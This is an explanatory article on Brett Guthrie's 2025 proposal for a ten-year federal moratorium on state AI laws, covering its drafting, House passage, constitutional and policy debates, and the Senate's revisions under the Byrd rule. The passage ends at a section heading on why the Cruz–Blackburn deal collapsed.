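# Brett Guthrie and the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

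## What did Guthrie propose, and how did it pass the House?

Brett Guthrie is a Republican who has represented Kentucky's second congressional district since 2009 and has chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since January 2025. The committee covers interstate commerce, telecommunications, consumer protection and data privacy, which is why much of the House's work on artificial intelligence (AI) goes through it. In May 2025 Guthrie released a clause that would have stopped every state from enforcing its own AI laws for ten years. The House passed this moratorium by one vote as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, H.R. 1. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

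The moratorium would have preempted state law, meaning that federal law would have displaced it. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one. Congress can also write into a statute that states may not act, which is called express preemption. The moratorium was of this second type, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Kevin Frazier is a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer is the think-tank analyst who first proposed a moratorium, so their account is sympathetic to it. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal AI rules.

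Guthrie used budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, to advance the moratorium. Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. The Senate's Byrd rule, however, lets senators strike provisions that are not really budgetary, on the advice of an official called the parliamentarian, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The rule doesn't apply in the House, where Guthrie needed only a majority.

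Several states had passed AI laws by then. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI in "high-risk" decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against discrimination. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also passed in 2024, protected people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation. Utah required some businesses to disclose that a customer was dealing with generative AI, and California's AB 2013 required developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Colorado and California laws were not due to take effect until 2026, so the moratorium would have blocked their enforcement before it began.

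### Thierer's "learning period"

The idea was about a year old when Guthrie took it up. On 29 May 2024 Thierer published a piece with the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, asking Congress for a "learning period" moratorium. He counted more than 700 federal and state AI proposals. He argued that Congress should block any new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing scheme or open-ended liability for algorithms, and should preempt state and local rules that hindered a national market. In his view, this would give small firms room to grow and legislators time to find out which of the feared problems were real.

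Guthrie's chief model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress barred states and localities from placing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. The law began as a three-year moratorium, as The Washington Times (2024) noted in an opinion piece, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described it as a ten-year moratorium when he floated a ten-year "learning period" for AI at a hearing on 8 May 2025. Cruz's figure was wrong, and the shorter term makes the precedent much weaker, since Congress at first restricted one kind of tax for three years, whereas Guthrie's clause would have restricted state law across a whole field for ten.

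Thierer brought the proposal to Guthrie's committee in the spring of 2025, when its working group on data privacy invited comments on topics that included state AI laws. His reply, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), is dated 3 April and addressed to Guthrie. Thierer reported that legislators across the country had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Far fewer become law. He preferred full preemption but doubted that Congress could agree on a federal framework, so he proposed the moratorium instead. The targets he named were laws on frontier models (the most capable AI systems), such as a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, and "AI discrimination" laws like Colorado's.

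Guthrie's text came out five weeks later. The timing and the resemblance make it likely, though not certain, that the clause drew on Thierer's work. But it restricted the states more than anything in his two papers. Thierer had wanted to hold back new federal mandates as well as state ones, but the clause bound only the states. It also covered laws already in force, while he had written about new regulations. In 2024 he had said that any preemption would need carve-outs for traditional state subjects such as education, insurance and law enforcement, but the clause as Guthrie released it had no carve-outs by subject. The ten-year figure does not come from either paper.

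### The text of section 43201

The clause was subsection (c) of section 43201, in the part of the bill on communications, directly after a plan to auction radio spectrum. The section first gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal information technology. The department could spend it on replacing its old business systems with commercial AI, on adopting AI models that made it more efficient, and on cybersecurity. The section did not make the money depend on what the states did. Hendrix reports that Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, guessed that the committee had put the funding and the clause together to help satisfy the Byrd rule. The committee could then argue that differing state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and so make it harder for the government to buy.

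The 11 May version of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) would have barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. Because the bar applied to enforcement, states could still have passed AI laws and kept them on the books, to be enforced from 2035. The wording left unclear whether private lawsuits could go ahead. Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, a singer can sue an imitator. The singer is a private party, but a state court would hear the case.

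The definitions were broad. An AI model was a software component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. The broadest definition was that of an automated decision system, which was any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a simplified output such as a score or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This would include processes that are not AI in the ordinary sense, such as a bank's credit score calculated with statistical methods from the 1980s.

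Guthrie's committee changed the wording before the House voted. The floor text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, bars state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that has "entered into interstate commerce". The first phrase emphasizes laws that hold AI back, though "otherwise regulating" makes it broad again. The second ties the clause to Congress's constitutional power over trade between states, but it narrows the bar very little because nearly every commercial AI product crosses a state line. The floor text also specifies laws "of that State", because the first draft, read literally, would have accidentally stopped state attorneys general from enforcing federal law on AI too. The committee also removed "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system, probably without much effect, since "tool" and "data system" remained.

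The most important change exempted any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the edits followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material and preserve criminal penalties for abuses of AI.

Apart from that exemption, the floor text lists what states could still enforce in three parts:

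- (i) laws whose main purpose and effect is to clear legal obstacles for AI, or to speed up procedures such as licensing and zoning so that people can adopt it;
- (ii) laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, for instance on design, documentation or civil liability, unless the requirement is federal or comes from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same way;
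- (iii) laws that charge no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

A generally applicable law covers AI only as part of a broader category, as a law against fraud covers all fraud, whether or not it involves AI. Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on part (ii) to argue that such laws would remain enforceable.

The drafters joined the three parts with "and". If a law has to meet all three, a fraud statute fails the first, since no legislature wrote one to promote AI. If meeting any one part is enough, the exception is far too broad, because part (iii) alone would save every AI law that charges no fee. Frazier and Thierer list the exceptions as separate items and do not discuss the conjunction. The drafters presumably wanted to save laws that promote AI and also laws that meet both (ii) and (iii), but nothing in the wording compels a court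 to read it that way. The committee version was worse because it joined four items with "and", two of which described different kinds of AI-friendly law. For the floor text, the drafters put an "or" between those two but kept the other "and".

### Three state laws under the floor text

If an employer in Denver buys a program that scores job applicants from 1 to 100, a Colorado-style law requires the employer to take reasonable care against discriminatory results, write a yearly impact assessment and notify rejected applicants, or face civil penalties. The moratorium would stop the state from enforcing that law, because the program is an automated decision system and the duties concern performance and documentation. The law is not generally applicable, since an employer whose staff read every application by hand does not have those duties. The moratorium might not cover a program that the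 employer wrote in-house and never sold, which may not have "entered into interstate commerce". Colorado's ordinary law against employment discrimination would probably still apply, whether a person or a program discriminated.

Frazier and Thierer suggest that a state could adapt by strengthening its general anti-discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use, instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending. This looks like bad advice under the bill's definitions, because automated decision systems are one of the three things states may not regulate, and part (ii) requires equal treatment with systems that are neither AI nor automated decision systems. Oddly, a state determined to keep its hiring law would have done better to make breaching it a misdemeanour, since that would seem to bring the duty under the criminal exemption.

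The second case is a general fraud statute. Suppose a company's chatbot gives customers false information about refunds, and the attorney general sues under a state law against deceptive practices that does not mention AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, told a hearing that where such laws do not single out AI, "the states will be free to do that". He was probably right, but the safer argument for his view is that a fraud statute does not regulate AI and so needs no exception. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bill never defines "regulating". They add that courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace the traditional powers of states, though lawyers dispute whether that presumption holds when a statute expressly preempts state law. A company with a good lawyer would certainly have argued that the moratorium barred the suit, and the misplaced "and"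 would have helped it.

The easiest of the three cases is a state law that makes it a crime to distribute AI-generated sexual images of a real person without consent. The committee text of 11 May would probably have blocked this law because it singles out AI, but the floor text would let prosecutors use it. The floor text's exemption applies to each provision separately, however. If the same act also let the state seek civil fines, the criminal exemption wouldn't cover that part, and whether it survived would depend on the exceptions that apply to any other AI law.

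### From committee to floor

Guthrie released the committee's print, time-stamped 3 p.m., on Sunday 11 May. The markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it forward, opened at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. Members had less than two days to read the text, and most also had other material to read. The committee had been instructed to find $880 billion in savings, and the fight was over Medicaid. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, called the AI clause a "shocking surprise addition".

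Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered the amendment on the moratorium. It lost 24 to 29, as did two other Democratic amendments to the communications part. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's record of the session, *Full Committee Markup* (2025), lists Pallone's amendment only by a file name, COMM19. A lobbying firm's summary, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *House Energy and Commerce Full Committee Reconciliation Markup* (2025), identifies its subject.

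The committee's record shows separate votes on four parts of its bill. The committee approved Subtitle C, Communications, which contained the moratorium, 29–24 without amendment. Some accounts give 30–24, but that was the vote on Subtitle D, Health, which came last, on the Wednesday afternoon. *House E&C Committee advances reconciliation bill* (2025), a notice from the American Hospital Association, gives 30–24 as the vote on the committee's whole portion, which is probably how the figure became attached to the AI clause. The record lists no vote on the whole portion.

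The bill then nearly stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. On 16 May the House Budget Committee, which had to combine the bill's parts, voted 21 to 16 against advancing it. According to the AHA, the five Republicans who joined the Democrats were Chip Roy, Ralph Norman, Andrew Clyde, Josh Brecheen and Lloyd Smucker. Party leaders negotiated over the weekend and the committee reversed itself, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *House Budget Committee overcomes conservative pushback to advance reconciliation package*.

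The last chance to remove the moratorium in the House came in the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments members may vote on. The committee met at one in the morning on 21 May, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 1* (2025), and sent the bill to the floor by 8 votes to 4. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium removed there but failed. Later that day, a subcommittee of Guthrie's committee held a hearing on AI regulation and American competitiveness, a week after the full committee had voted for the moratorium.

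On 22 May the House passed H.R. 1 by 215 to 214. The full House never voted on the moratorium separately, and most of the debate was about taxes and spending, so the vote is poor evidence of how many members supported it. The bill then went to the Senate, where John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had already said he thought the moratorium was "unlikely to make it" past the parliamentarian (Fortune, 2025).

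## Why did Guthrie want states to stop enforcing AI laws, and what did critics answer?

Guthrie began making his case a month before he released the moratorium, though at first it had little to do with the states. On 9 April 2025 he brought Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, before his full committee for a hearing on AI and energy. Guthrie told the committee that hearing Schmidt present *Genesis*, a book on AI that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, had given him "a sense of mission" for his time as chairman. In the hearing transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2025), he describes winning "the war for AI" against China as being as important as keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency. He said the country had the brainpower and the capital but needed energy and "the correct regulatory framework". He wanted both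 parties to agree on that framework because investors had told him they could not plan around rules that changed every two to four years.

Guthrie did not mention state laws in his opening statement, but two of the witnesses did. Schmidt complained that overlapping local, state and federal rules were slowing things down, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI, asked Congress for a single federal standard.

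Guthrie is also quoted as accusing Democrats of a "fear campaign" on 12 May, the day after the clause came out. Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Proposes 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations* (2025) misleadingly presents this as his answer to critics of the moratorium. In the statement, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Responds to Democrats' Fear Mongering on Reconciliation Text*, he complains about attacks on the whole budget bill and then immediately defends its changes to Medicaid.

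He did defend the moratorium at the markup that began the next day. He told members that Congress needed a single national standard and admitted that it had none: "I'm not saying we have, but we're hopefully going to find a solution." Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) adds that Guthrie credited the wording to Jay Obernolte and other members of the bipartisan House AI Task Force, which Obernolte had co-chaired. Thierer was therefore not the only likely source. According to Broadband Breakfast, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, had also sent the committee comments that resemble parts of the clause.

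On 21 May Guthrie was in the Rules Committee for most of the night, so John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, read his opening statement to the subcommittee hearing on AI regulation. Guthrie arrived later to ask questions. He said of the right amount of regulation that "the answer is not zero".

By June, Guthrie was defending the moratorium's purpose more than its length. At a Semafor event on 11 June, he said the Senate would probably shorten it. He wanted "enough time for us to get a bill that has federal standards", and he wanted that bill to be bipartisan (Mueller, 2025, *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*). He also conceded that "we didn't socialize it" enough among Republicans. At a Media Institute lunch on 24 June, however, he said the moratorium had been in the package from the beginning and should have surprised nobody.

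### Interstate commerce and the Tenth Amendment

At the Media Institute, Guthrie argued that AI falls to his committee under the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that lets Congress regulate trade among the states. At the markup, he had argued that a patchwork of state laws is unworkable because, for example, AI companies run data centres that draw their power from another state. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) summarises that remark.

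This is a good argument that Congress may regulate AI. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat who opposed the moratorium, agreed that the committee's job was to write law for the whole nation. But the argument is a much weaker reason for states not to regulate AI as well. A Colorado rule on hiring software concerns how an employer treats an applicant in Denver, and the source of the electricity makes no difference to that applicant. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) gives the critics' best reply, which is that organisations use these tools in particular communities, where local officials are often the first to hear complaints and see a pattern of harm.

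A better version of Guthrie's argument is that a company that trains one model for the whole country cannot easily train another for California, so California's rules on training may bind people in Kentucky, who cannot vote in California. He may have meant this on 24 June when he said that "we want to prevent 50 states having a national standard", a confusing remark reported in Communications Daily's *Guthrie Plans Cable Act 'Update'; More AI Moratorium Changes Possible*. This argument supports preempting state laws on how companies build models, but it does little to justify preempting laws on how a landlord or an insurer uses one, which the moratorium also covered.

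Some opponents thought the clause was unconstitutional as well as unwise. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, and Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Virginia delegate, led a group of Democratic state legislators who called it "far, far too broad" and cited the Tenth Amendment. That amendment reserves to the states and the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The amendment alone does little to support their case, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

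Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy, an editor at the IAPP, that the moratorium was in tension with *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) because Congress would be restraining the states "absent any semblance of federal regulation". In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting but did not ban the betting itself. The Court reads the Tenth Amendment as forbidding Congress to "commandeer" the states, which means Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures.

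*Murphy* also contains the best answer to Tene. The Court explained that Congress can preempt state law if it uses one of its own powers and the statute is best read as regulating private parties, even if the wording is addressed to states. It gave the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which gives airlines a right to set their own fares and routes by forbidding states to regulate them. The moratorium looks much more like the airline law than the betting law, because it would have given AI companies and their customers a right to operate free of state AI rules. Congress also doesn't need to pass federal AI rules before it can preempt state ones, as DLA Piper notes, though preemption without federal rules is uncommon. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, for example, barred some state taxes without putting a federal tax in their place.

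*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) argues that the clause strained the limits of preemption because it would have displaced state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal law. Express preemption in general can do this, so the argument shows that the clause was unusually broad, but much less clearly that it was invalid.

The Tenth Amendment argument is strongest when a state law governs the state's own agencies. New Hampshire, for example, forbids its agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. If Congress stopped New Hampshire from enforcing that law, it would be telling the state how to run its agencies without freeing any private party from regulation. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, thinks the law would probably have survived the moratorium, because it does not appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce.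 A court would have had good reason to agree, if only to avoid the constitutional question. Most of the moratorium would probably have withstood a challenge, but it never became law, so no court ruled on it.

### The patchwork and what it costs

Guthrie gave his fullest account of the patchwork of state laws in the statement that Joyce read on 21 May. He said state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, with different definitions, requirements and means of enforcement. He argued that small businesses would struggle to follow 50 sets of rules, while larger competitors could afford to comply. The federal government would also suffer, he said, because state laws might keep developers from building the tools it needed or lead them to charge taxpayers more.

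Guthrie's colleagues relied heavily on the argument that state laws would hurt small firms most. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, had made it at the markup. Obernolte told the May hearing that large technology companies could cope with a thousand state laws and that the moratorium was for "two innovators in a garage". Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst said his own digital-asset start-up had found it hard to compete across state lines because it lacked the lawyers and compliance staff of its larger rivals.

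Legal costs plausibly fall hardest on small firms, since much of the cost of reading a law is the same for a company of five as for one of 50,000. Even Haykel, who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, accepts that preemption could spare start-ups high compliance costs. But nobody at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's May hearing could say how high (transcript in *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had voted against his state's AI law as a legislator, asked Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce for data on the cost of contradictory state laws. The Chamber supported the moratorium, so Heather had reason to give a number, but he replied that he didn't know of good data on what Colorado's law would cost companies and that it was "very early days" for such estimates.

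Supporters gave cost figures from Europe. Guthrie said that complying with one requirement of the European Union's AI Act costs €330,000. He attributed this to "a study" without naming it or the requirement, and Heather repeated the figure without a source. Thierer cited a Wall Street Journal report that 40 percent of European companies' IT spending goes to regulatory compliance, but that figure is not specific to AI rules. Neither figure measures what a firm in Ohio would pay to follow the laws of Colorado and Utah.

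The count of 1,000 bills is also weak evidence of the burden on companies, because they don't have to comply with a bill until it becomes law. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the large technology companies, told the hearing that about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes. Those bills would not affect a start-up that automates bookkeeping. Kak added that small businesses buy AI as well as build it, and that without state rules they would have less protection from "snake-oil salesmen". If Guthrie's main worry was the two people in a garage, Congress could have exempted only small firms from state AI laws, whereas the moratorium would have given the largest companies the same relief.

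Haykel judged that the moratorium would probably void an Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in hiring and Utah's disclosure law. He thought it might also void part of Texas's general privacy law, which lets people opt out of automated profiling. Republicans sponsored the Utah and Texas laws, so the dispute was not only about Democratic states regulating too much.

The critics' evidence had problems too. Kak told the committee about a system in Arkansas that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people and another in Michigan that falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Both are good reasons to regulate AI, but they involved public benefit programmes, and if Haykel is right about New Hampshire, states could have kept restricting what their own agencies do. Kak's examples of chatbots and voice-cloning scams bear more directly on the moratorium because they involve private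 products.

### China, Europe and catastrophic risk

On 24 June Guthrie said "We have to beat China", and that doing so took brainpower, capital, energy and "the right regulatory structure", almost the same list he had given in April. His usual example of the wrong structure was Europe, though he had also warned against regulating like California, in a remark that Thierer quoted at the May hearing. Guthrie told that hearing that the American and European economies were about the same size in 2008 and that the American one was now about 75 percent bigger (he had said 80 in April). He acknowledged that Europe's privacy law was only part of the reason, though "a big part of it".

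Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, answered that the United States owed its lead to decades of public spending on research, immigration and lenient bankruptcy laws, and that Europe had done less in all three areas. Bhargava, who wanted federal rules to replace state ones, partly agreed with her. He thought Europe regulated too much, but said regulation was not the only reason it was behind, and mentioned its fragmented markets and 24 official languages.

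Even if European regulation did most of the damage, American state laws would not necessarily do the same. Kak said that the two had "nothing in common", which goes too far, because Colorado's law and the EU's both single out "high-risk" uses of AI. But she was right that Colorado's law mostly requires disclosures and impact assessments. By Heather's own figures, the United States was far ahead of China while states were free to legislate. Its private AI investment in 2024 was 12 times China's, and its developers produced 40 leading models to China's 15. Colorado's law was not yet in force, so those figures can't show that laws like it are harmless, but they make it harder to believe that the United States had to block such laws to stay ahead.

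In April, Schmidt told the committee that AI more intelligent than humans could arrive within a decade and that nobody was prepared for it, and he spoke of cyber and biological attacks. Guthrie thanked him for a "sober assessment" and then asked about energy, Europe's mistakes and the technology's military implications. In May, he dismissed the idea of sending algorithms to an "FDA-style entity" for approval "while China is just turning them out". In the transcripts and press reports from April to June, Guthrie described the danger as China developing the technology first, and made no remark about people losing control of AI systems or about AI causing a catastrophe by itself.

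The moratorium would have stopped states from acting on the other danger. Haykel lists New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, among the frontier-model laws the moratorium would have curbed. Schmidt himself had asked for "light touch regulation around cyber and bio threats". David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, told the same hearing that companies should have to test new models with the government's weapons experts.

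### Time to write a federal standard

Guthrie also argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a national standard, and Obernolte gave the best reason to believe this. He told the May hearing that states which had passed privacy laws felt a "creative ownership" over them and had become the chief opponents of a federal privacy law that would override theirs. If AI went the same way, each new state law would make a federal standard harder to pass. He added that he would like the moratorium to last "months, not years", and that the ten-year term was meant to motivate everyone to negotiate.

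Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, businesses and consumers, but she opposed the moratorium because it "sets another disincentive for us to act urgently or even in time". Kak thought Congress's record did "not inspire confidence", and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had said at the markup that Congress had enacted none of the AI Task Force's proposals. Trahan blamed Republican leaders for killing a bipartisan privacy bill the year before. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who was chairing, replied that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier one. If both are right, that is a reason to doubt that Congress would use the ten years to legislate.

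Trahan's argument is stronger, because the moratorium would have removed companies' reason to negotiate over a federal law. A company that faces a dozen state AI laws has a reason to accept some federal rules in exchange for getting rid of the state ones. Once Congress has suspended those laws until 2035, the same company has nothing to gain from a federal bill and can wait. The moratorium would have given a new reason to negotiate only to people who want AI regulated, and they were already willing to.

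State officials were also frustrated with Congress. Forty state attorneys general supported a letter of 16 May from the National Association of Attorneys General. At the hearing, Kathy Castor summarised its argument that states had acted because Congress had not, passing laws on AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls. The criminal exemption in the floor text met part of this complaint, but it would not have protected a civil law on rents. In a letter to Guthrie and Pallone on 13 May, Tim Storey, director of the bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures, asked them on its behalf to remove the moratorium and warned that it might break the Byrd rule.

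In Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025), Guthrie replied to state leaders, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing." This was wrong about the text the House had passed. Section 43201 contained no federal rules for AI, did not require anyone to write them, and set no deadline for Congress to act. Guthrie said the pause need last only until his committee had produced a standard, but the bill fixed the term at ten years, even if the committee produced nothing.

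He could have made the more defensible argument that general laws would still apply. Thierer told the hearing that laws on deceptive practices and civil rights already cover AI, and quoted the Massachusetts attorney general to that effect. Kak answered that such laws mostly work after the harm is done, through slow and expensive litigation. She cited the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, a harm that no later lawsuit could remedy.

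Guthrie could also point to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump had signed on 19 May and which makes online platforms remove sexual images, including AI-generated ones, that people post without the subject's consent. His committee had handled the bill, and the House had passed it by 409 to 2. The Act is evidence that Congress can pass a narrow AI law when almost everyone agrees, although Kak noted that states had acted on deepfakes well before. A general standard was much harder to achieve. The Task Force whose members Guthrie credited with the moratorium had not proposed such a standard in its report either. According to Pallone's statement to the May hearing, the report recommended that Congress study preemption, and be precise about definitions and scope if it went ahead.

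A bill could easily have done what Guthrie described by ending the pause when Congress passed a standard, or after a couple of years if it didn't. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI law and come to regret parts of it, supported a moratorium but, as Hendrix reports, preferred one of two to four years. By late June Guthrie was also open to a shorter term, but senators were by then rewriting the moratorium.

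## Why did the Senate remove the moratorium by 99 votes to 1?

The House text would probably have broken the Byrd rule, so Senate Republicans had to rewrite it. Every provision of a reconciliation bill must change federal spending or revenue, and that change must be more than "merely incidental" to the provision's other purposes. Guthrie's clause restricted what states could enforce and had no direct effect on the federal budget. *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (Weil, 2025) describes one way to satisfy the rule by showing that a provision is a necessary term or condition of another provision that spends or raises money.

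Supporters took that route with the Department of Commerce's $500 million, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would keep the department from modernising, according to IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025). Weil, a law professor at Touro, rightly thought the argument "strains credulity". A state rule on how insurers score their customers doesn't stop the department from buying software. If state laws had been an obstacle, Congress could have exempted only the products the department bought.

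Precedent was also against the House text. In 2021 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that a higher minimum wage did not belong in a reconciliation bill, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected it to affect the budget substantially. She gave the same advice about legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Weil notes that both measures were more closely connected to federal money than the moratorium, and that the Democrats, who then held the majority, accepted her advice. Republicans could have overruled her with a simple majority in 2025, but their leader, John Thune, had already said that doing so for border security and taxes would be "totally akin to killing the filibuster".

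### $500 million or $42 billion?

On 5 June Ted Cruz released a version that made the moratorium a condition of federal money. It added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, a program of about $42 billion in grants to states for internet access, and required states to pause their AI laws for ten years to be eligible. The law blog Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) explains that tying the restriction to spending made a favourable ruling easier to get. On Saturday 21 June MacDonough ruled in the Republicans' favour (Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025)).

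Under the new design, states could have refused the pause if only the $500 million depended on it. Split equally among the 50 states, that money would come to $10 million each, and California was unlikely to give up its AI laws for that amount. The states that regulated most would have kept their laws, and the patchwork Guthrie complained about would have survived. If all BEAD funding depended on the pause, few states could have refused, but the moratorium would have threatened rural broadband, which many Republican senators wanted for their states.

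Cruz insisted that only the $500 million was at stake. By 25 June he was calling the moratorium a voluntary "temporary pause". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, replied that the revised text still covered all $42.45 billion. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she pointed to a ban on committing money under "this section" to states that had not complied, and argued that the phrase meant the entire BEAD statute. The federal government had already committed the original grants to the states, but the states had not yet committed them to the companies that would build the networks, so in her view the ban could freeze that money too.

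Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million. On her reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing its AI disclosure law before it could pay anyone to build a network, even if it never asked for any of the new money. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, thought a court would most likely read the text as she did. It also noted that the text seemed to let private parties enforce the moratorium, which would be hard to justify as a necessary condition of a grant to a state.

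MacDonough reopened her review that week. On 26 June senators said she wanted a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). The next day Senate Democrats announced that she would allow the moratorium if its conditions applied only to the $500 million. Cruz said "The issue is settled" and treated this as a second victory.

The next version, amendment 2602, printed in full in the Congressional Record for 30 June, required compliance only from states that took some of the new money. This addressed most of Cantwell's argument about Utah, but not all of it. If a state took the money and then broke the pause, the government could "deobligate", or take back, "grant funds awarded to" it, and the amendment did not limit this to the new funds. Utah could have kept its $317 million safe by refusing the offer, but accepting perhaps $10 million would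 arguably have put the larger grant at risk.

Cantwell also warned that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money. She was predicting how Lutnick might act, since the amendment did not expressly let him force states to accept the money.

### The compromise with Blackburn

Amendment 2602 was a deal between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on his committee. She had been one of the moratorium's most prominent critics, and on 18 June she had appeared with Cantwell at a press conference to defend Tennessee's ELVIS Act. On Sunday 29 June she announced that she and Cruz had agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five. Earlier that month, Guthrie had predicted a shorter term. Cruz later told the Senate that President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement".

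The compromise listed kinds of generally applicable law that states could keep enforcing, including laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The amendment also corrected the misplaced "and" in the House text, so that a law was exempt if it either promoted AI or was generally applicable, as long as it imposed no unreasonable fee.

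However, the exception for generally applicable laws covered only those that address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Suppose a state forbids social media companies from promoting self-harm videos to children, whether a person or a program selects them, and then sues a company whose program did so. Although the law appears to be exempt because it concerns child online safety, the company could argue that complying would require it to check every user's age and rebuild the program that earns most of its money, and that this burden is undue. If the judge agreed, the exception would not apply, and the state could not enforce the law against that program until 2030.

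The amendment did not define how much burden was too much, or make clear who had to prove it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell said that states, school districts and parents would have to prove it. The test would also have tended to put stricter laws at greater risk, since they usually cost companies more. A court might have read the test narrowly, because Congress would be unlikely to list child safety laws as exceptions only to cancel them. But the state would have had to go through the lawsuit to find out.

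Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, had raised a similar worry at the June press conference, before the compromise existed. He thought traditional laws clearly covered some abuses, such as landlords using AI to push up rents. But he expected technology companies to argue that the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case involving a product with an AI component (Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025)). The burden test would have given the companies another argument.

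Older laws were at risk too. Arkansas has restricted automated telemarketing calls since 1981. Cantwell argued that laws of this kind were not generally applicable, because they treat automated dialling differently from dialling by a person. Her argument seems right if a dialling machine counts as an automated decision system, but that is less clear.

The compromise also lacked the House text's exemption for laws with criminal penalties. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) cites a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Utah prosecutors could have enforced this law under the House text, but under the compromise's exception for laws on child sexual abuse material, it would also have had to pass the burden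 test.

### Why the deal collapsed

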